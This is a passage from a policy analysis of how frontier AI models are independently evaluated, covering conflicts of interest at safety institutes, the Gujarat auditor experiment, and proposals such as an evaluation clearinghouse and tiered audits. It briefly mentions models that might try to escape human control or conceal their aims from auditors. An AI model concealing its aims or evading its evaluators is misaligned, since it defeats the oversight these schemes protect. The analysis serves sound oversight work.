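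The press reported a different reason. According to MeriTalk, *The Washington Post* found that the government removed Burns after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. If so, the people who vetted him had missed one of his most important previous jobs. NDTV notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time.

A staff member's recent job at a company is a reasonable concern when the institute tests that company's models. Federal ethics rules normally bar new officials from working on matters involving a former employer for a year. An institute can manage this for one scientist among many, but a director who couldn't supervise tests of Anthropic's models would miss a large part of the institute's work.

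But the reports mention only Anthropic, even though Burns had also worked for OpenAI. Christiano had ties to both companies and kept his job. A general rule against hiring from AI companies would have applied to all of these ties, so the decision looks more like a reaction to the quarrel with Anthropic than an effort to keep the institute impartial. The White House could have had other, undisclosed reasons. Whatever its reasons, an official who sees a director lose his job over a past employer may become reluctant to publish anything that helps that employer, which would also threaten impartial testing.

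### Does a shared background narrow the risks?

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote the paper *AI safety via debate* in 2018. Irving later became the UK institute's chief scientist, Christiano led AI safety at the American institute, and Amodei runs Anthropic, whose models both institutes test. Irving is one of several senior people at the UK institute who came from AI companies. Much less is known about departures, and the institute does not appear to publish figures on how many of its staff leave for AI companies.

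People who have worked together, read the same papers and taken money from the same donors may agree on which dangers matter without noticing what they have left out. Critics of Open Philanthropy made a similar argument in 2023, saying that its network cared too much about distant risks and too little about the harm AI was already doing. The institutes' tests do focus much more on hacking, weapons and loss of control than on discrimination or jobs.

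Shared background can't be the whole explanation. The administration that removed Burns has little sympathy for effective altruism, yet its executive order on frontier models deals with hacking and leaves out discrimination. Governments usually worry about attacks on their own networks, whoever advises them.

Defenders of these hires usually reply that hardly anyone else can do the work. The British government started with one frontier AI researcher and could not have built a testing institute without hiring from companies and the nonprofits around them. Former employees also know a company's weak points, and Zwetsloot says some are quite critical of their old employers because of what they saw there.

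This is convincing for the technical work of testing a model, but less so for choosing what to test. A specialist in employment law or hospital safety can recognise a serious risk in their own field without having trained a frontier model, and the UK institute's grants for research on hospitals and power grids show that a government can bring such people in.

### The safeguards and their gaps

A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars American officials from working on a specific matter that would affect their own finances, their spouse's, or those of an organisation on whose board they sit, unless they get a waiver. An official who owns shares in an AI company must usually sell them or stay out of matters that affect the company, and an official negotiating for a job there must usually stay out of those matters too. Former officials may not represent a company to the government on a specific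 matter they handled, but the rules generally don't stop a tester from joining that company the day after leaving government. British civil servants may need permission for a new job for up to two years after they leave.

Nonprofits mostly write their own rules, even when they do similar work:

| Safeguard | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | Christiano stays out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations | Advice on general guidelines, and knowledge of rivals' tests |
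| Divestment | Moskovitz gave his Anthropic shares to his charity | The charity's budget still benefits if Anthropic grows |
| Disclosure | RAND names funders that gave at least $100,000 | Which donors own shares in AI companies |
| Refusing money | METR takes no donations from frontier company employees | Former employees and outside investors |
| Waiting periods | Limits on what former officials may do | No such law covers nonprofit evaluators who join a company |

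Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but it works badly when money passes through an intermediary. Horizon has received millions of dollars through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which distributes money on behalf of many wealthy technology donors. The public can see the foundation's name but often not the original donor's, so it can't tell whether that donor has a stake in the policies Horizon's fellows work on.

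## Which arrangements would reduce conflicts of interest and wasted effort?

Most current safeguards rely on evaluators and officials to disclose conflicts of interest or recuse themselves. AI companies still usually decide who examines them and on what terms, which is the main source of these conflicts. The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from India, where economists redesigned a market for factory auditors and measured whether the auditors became more honest.

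### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor measures air and water pollution on three visits and sends a report to the state's pollution control board, which can close a factory or cut off its electricity. The rules looked strict, since the board recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

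Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a full audit cost about 40,000, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants subject to these private audits in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, into the new system in 2009 and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

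- **Assignment:** the researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment:** the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- **Checks:** engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Bonuses:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

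The researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants in the old system, without telling the auditors. At these plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% actually did. The auditors favoured figures just under the limit, presumably because much lower ones would have looked suspicious.

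Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Firms that worked in both systems at once were more truthful about the plants they had been assigned than about the plants that had hired them, so it is unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

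The researchers introduced all four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they found some non-experimental evidence that the bonuses helped. They followed the plants for only two years, and warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. The board still found the evidence good enough to act on, and in 2015 it introduced software across the state that assigns auditors at random, so neither the factory nor the regulator now has any say in who audits whom.

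### Accountants and aircraft

The United States supervises the auditors of listed companies but lets the companies choose them. In 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that registers these auditors, inspects their work and can fine them. Congress also limited the other services that an auditor may sell to a client. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but as Duflo and colleagues note, Congress did not adopt the idea.

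The board made auditors answer to someone besides their clients, but it was also open to influence. The accounting firm KPMG hired board staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let it revise those files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. An overseer of AI auditors would face this problem from the start, because it would recruit from the same small group of experts as the firms it supervised.

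The Federal Aviation Administration authorised certain Boeing employees to check on its behalf whether aircraft met its rules. They knew the aircraft better than almost anyone outside the company, and this kind of expertise is also the usual argument for letting AI companies test their own models. But Boeing paid them and controlled their careers. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

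Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that the system of delegation had built-in conflicts of interest and that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software from the regulator. Later that year Congress gave the regulator the power to approve each authorised employee and outlawed interference with their work.

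METR's team at Anthropic is in a better position than those Boeing employees because METR, rather than Anthropic, employs its members. The Boeing arrangement more closely resembles California's and New York's laws, which leave a developer's own staff to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

### What carries over to AI

Preventing AI companies from choosing their evaluators and paying them directly would be as useful as it was in Gujarat, and payment through a shared pool would be easy to arrange. If five leading developers each contributed $2 million a year, the pool would match the US institute's budget.

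Random assignment would be harder for frontier AI than it was in Gujarat. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and more of them wanted to take part than the researchers needed. Frontier AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, and they specialise, so a lottery could assign virologists to test a model's hacking ability. Drawing lots within each subject would avoid that, but some subjects might have only one or two evaluators. Evaluators also need time to learn how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where this is expensive, as it is for financial auditors, an assignment should probably last longer than a year.

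Repeat checks could carry over if the company keeps an exact copy of the model that the first team tested. But the rate would have to rise. If inspectors check a share *q* of reports at random, and an auditor files *n* false ones, then:

**Chance of checking at least one false report = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ**

With *q* at 20%, an auditor who files ten false reports has an 89% chance of having at least one checked, compared with 20% for an evaluator who softens a single important report. Frontier evaluators write few reports, so a second team would need to check most of them to be much of a deterrent. That might be feasible with about five leading companies, though it would take up scarce staff.

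The accuracy bonus is the part least suited to AI. The engineers in Gujarat used the same instruments as the auditors, so a sizeable difference between their readings was hard to explain innocently. But two careful teams can honestly disagree about whether a model would try to escape human control. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with the checkers, they would have a reason to avoid unusual methods, and an evaluator who found a danger everyone else had missed would earn less.

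Duflo and colleagues also think that factories cut pollution because they expected honest reports to lead to penalties. An honest report about an AI model might have much less effect in the United States, because no federal law on frontier models penalizes a bad result.

### A federal clearinghouse

The proposal closest to the Gujarat system is *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit. It calls on Congress to create a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee their work. Companies that opted in would pay the clearinghouse a fee to fund the audits. The clearinghouse would then assign each company an auditor, so the company could no longer reward a lenient auditor with another contract.

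The federation compares this with the independent testing of cars, toys, drugs and aircraft. The 737 MAX weakens the aircraft comparison, but it also shows why who employs the people doing the checks matters more than the wording of a scheme.

There may be too few auditors for the clearinghouse to assign. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, an older report from the Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications policy, found a "substantial gap" between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* still calls the field young, although Fathom campaigns for private verification and has an interest in sounding optimistic. The federation argues that a steady income would attract new auditors. It probably would over several years, but a new firm can't buy the experience that METR's staff have gained by working with unreleased models.

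The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) offers a simpler solution, which is for a government body to do the assessments itself. With only about five frontier developers to assess, it could perhaps work faster and more independently than a private industry built from scratch. But the paper also identifies a flaw in a plan that would require the US institute to test every model before release. Developers could release a model if the testers missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models it hadn't finished testing.

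The federation prefers private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have, in its view, weakened the independence of federal agencies. The same concern applies to a federal clearinghouse, since a president who can influence it could steer a friendly auditor towards one company and a hostile one towards another. Assigning auditors at random, as Gujarat's software does, would take that choice away from officials. Congress could require a random draw by law and have the clearinghouse publish each result.

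The fee is also voluntary, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless customers or insurers insisted on an audit.

### Outside assessors for the secret benchmark

In October the Federation of American Scientists published a narrower plan to repair Executive Order 14409. The federation objects that the NSA's director both helps set the order's threshold and decides which models exceed it, and that nobody outside the process has the expertise and authority to catch a mistake.

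The plan would have the Defense Department appoint some of its FFRDCs as assessors. It names centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT and Carnegie Mellon University. The centres would examine the evidence, and federal agencies would make the final decision. The plan is modelled on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors test a service before officials accept it. The centres would be more independent of industry than FedRAMP's assessors, whom cloud companies normally hire.

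An extra assessor takes time and money. The federation replies that the centres already have contracts and facilities. These would keep the cost down, but the assessors would still have to share the 30-day window with the agencies.

A bigger weakness is that the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and pays for them. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre on the list. These assessors might hesitate to tell their own client it was wrong. They would still be useful for catching technical errors, which is most of what the federation wants from them, but a sponsor outside the Defense Department would make them a more convincing check on the NSA's judgement.

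The plan's other half would cost very little. The order gives no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or water company could then see whether it qualified, and outsiders could notice if a politically connected firm got access without meeting the criteria.

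### Frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out the most detailed auditing scheme. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits. The audits would cover a whole company, including its security, safety decisions and the models it uses only internally. They would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction.

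Audits differ in how much they can establish, so the scheme grades them on four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly facts about particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | A fuller view of the company, with more private information and less reliance on its word | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
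| 3 | A still broader view that takes fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

This would help readers who now see "independent" applied to very different kinds of work. By these definitions, METR's access to Anthropic since October probably comes closer to level 2 than a short test of a finished model does. Each finding would also state the conditions it depends on and expire when they change. An audit of a model's safeguards, for example, might stay valid only until the company next changed them.

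There are no settled standards to audit against, a problem Ajeya Cotra also raised. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found many open questions about the science and the field's independence. Brundage and colleagues can reply that much of an audit doesn't depend on new science. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, who overruled whom before a release, and whether a thief could access the model's weights. Financial auditors do comparable work every year. The reply is much weaker for the danger that a model conceals its aims, because an auditor may confirm that a company followed its procedure without learning whether the procedure works.

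The public might also take "audited" to mean "safe". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. A company that passed a level 1 audit might use the result in court as evidence of care, even though the auditor had relied mostly on the company's own information.

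#### Who audits the auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit modelled on the accounting oversight board. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, raises the question of auditor accreditation under the September White House accord (Desai 2026, in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from an accreditation rule, but the accord's promise to hire an independent auditor does need such a rule.

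As KPMG showed, the overseer itself could be captured. The scheme's main defence is a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. This would be a serious drawback in a field with so few experts, who often change jobs quickly. By the time Ziosi (2026) appeared in *Trust but Verify*, a November report on carrying out California's law, one of its listed contributors had gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and two to Coefficient Giving. None of them did anything improper, but a strict waiting period would have delayed the first two if they had wanted to return to auditing.

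Evaluators have also tried to write their own rules. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories asked that no AI company own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that the employment check in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

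His most difficult point is that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. Having someone other than the company assign evaluators can fix this in a way that disclosure forms cannot. It is therefore odd that the January scheme, which proposes standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, says only that alternatives to payment by the company should be "urgently explored". Several of the scheme's contributors work for organisations that would carry out the audits, including Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

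### Independent verification organisations

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes another proposal, which relies on competition between private verifiers. A government decides what outcomes an AI system must achieve and licenses expert organisations to check whether it does. Developers can opt in, and those that pass get a mark of trust and "legal clarity", presumably some protection if they are sued. The government doesn't have to write technical rules that would soon be out of date, and verifiers have a reason to invent better tests.

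Airia's *Who are independent verification organizations and what do they audit* describes a draft bill that would require large developers to undergo audits by state-licensed verifiers twice a year. The verifier could have no direct business relationship with the developer. Airia sells AI software to businesses, so it is not a neutral source, but it rightly objects that such a licence means little until somebody specifies what the verifier must examine.

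Gujarat's old system is a serious warning because its certified private auditors also competed for clients, and they did so by charging fees too low to cover the work and reporting what the client wanted. Gujarat's board could take away a bad auditor's licence, aLicensing safeguard that supporters can cite, but that power wasn't enough while nobody was checking the readings. A licensing scheme would need regular checks on the verifiers' findings, and preferably a rule that the developer doesn't choose its verifier.

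Anthropic has taken several positions on this question. In June it proposed that developers hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, with a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping", according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The draft bill that leaked in October let evaluators certify themselves. By the end of November, Amodei was calling for licensed evaluators. The June version offered the best protection against conflicts of interest because it was the only one of the three known to address who matches evaluators with developers.

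### Amodei's five principles

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls his plan an early outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what each principle would require:

1. **Risk assessment:** a company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
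2. **Testing:** government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other areas of national security.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** outsiders would get roughly an employee's access to a company's safety practices and controls.
4. **A limit on self-improvement:** a company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
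5. **Pacing:** the law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Under the second principle, the government could block a model's release, and even its training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. This is the strongest power in any of these proposals, and today's voluntary testing agreements don't give it to the government.

A government could misuse such a power against a company it disliked. Amodei proposes a "well-defined administrative process" to avoid arbitrary and secret decisions. The forced suspension of Anthropic's two models in June shows why such a process matters. A good process would require officials to publish their reasons and allow a quick appeal, but would still let them act within hours in an emergency.

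The third principle improves access but may create a new conflict of interest. People who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share their view of the risks. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argued that auditors can't stay impartial once deeply involved with a client. The Gujarat results suggest that better incentives can overcome at least some of this bias, though those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Rotating the evaluators inside an AI company every year or two would help, but some of what they had learned would be lost.

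Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one careless company could put everyone at risk. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted parts of the plan. It waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on improving later models, and has delayed training its next model until January. These steps have drawbacks for the company, but it can reverse them at any time.

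### The proposals compared

Gujarat's experimental system is in the first row for comparison:

| Arrangement | Who picks and pays the evaluator | Who accredits it | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw, with a flat fee from a central pool | The pollution regulator | The regulator and the plant | Warnings, closure or loss of electricity |
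| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, from fees paid by companies that opt in | The clearinghouse | Not covered by its four main recommendations | Not covered by its four main recommendations |
| FFRDC assessors | The Defense Department, which already funds the centres | The Defense Department | The federal agencies that decide | Agencies decide whether the model is covered |
| Frontier AI auditing | Usually the company, on standard terms, until somebody finds a better way to pay | An accreditation programme, under a nonprofit overseer | Boards and executives, sometimes regulators, with a summary for the public | Depends on customers, insurers and regulators |
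| Verification organisations | Usually the company, from a list of licensed verifiers | The government | The public learns that a company has passed | No mark of trust or legal benefit |
| Amodei's principles | Government agencies test, or license others to do it | The government | Evaluators or regulators get the sensitive details | The government can block the model |

A good law could combine several of these arrangements. The clearinghouse is the best model for choosing and paying auditors, the January scheme for explaining how much an audit proves, and Amodei's plan for what happens after the audit. The clearinghouse and the power to block models also work better together, because an independent finding protects no one if nobody acts on it, and a government that can block models should have to rely on evidence from someone it didn't handpick.

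### Saving effort

A clearinghouse could also reduce wasted work by tracking which evaluators were examining which models, an overview nobody has today. It could send a second team only when that team used a different method or when a finding was important enough to check. The Evaluator Forum's letter proposes a partial solution, in which each company would admit several organisations with different expertise. It also proposes that evaluators be free to report where they disagree with one another.

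Assurance levels could reduce duplicated work between governments. If a British audit report gave its assurance level, methods and expiry date, an official in Brussels could decide whether to rely on it or repeat only the doubtful parts. This wouldn't work for secret tests, because another government can't rely on a report it hasn't seen. It also wouldn't have prevented September's dispute over whether the Americans should test before the British, because that dispute was about control of the models.

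Lawmakers could also make it easier for outsiders to test models without a company's invitation. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours, which would legally protect outsiders who test a model in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want similar protection for auditors who follow established practice. Researchers would still need the developer's consent to access an unreleased model, but they could examine released ones without fearing a lawsuit or a closed account. More of them could then gain the experience that the field lacks.

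### What has become law

Lawmakers have adopted few of these ideas so far. The EU's Code of Practice expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) explains. The developer still picks the evaluator. A regulator chooses and pays the outside experts only when the EU AI Office tests a model itself, under contracts the office signed this year.

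California and New York settled for disclosure about outside evaluation, while the Illinois legislature approved mandatory audits. Ziosi's November report counts Illinois among the states with a framework inspired by California's. The Federation of American Scientists lists Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 among recent laws that have made assessment a bigger part of AI policy. According to *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026), Virginia was still studying how verification organisations could work credibly.

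Congress has passed none of the federal proposals. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors, the clearinghouse and Amodei's principles will have to wait for the new Congress in January, when Democrats take control of both houses. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that President Trump would veto any regulation the Democrats passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing and might cooperate. The plan for FFRDC assessors and public criteria could go ahead sooner, because the president could probably adopt most of it by amending his order.
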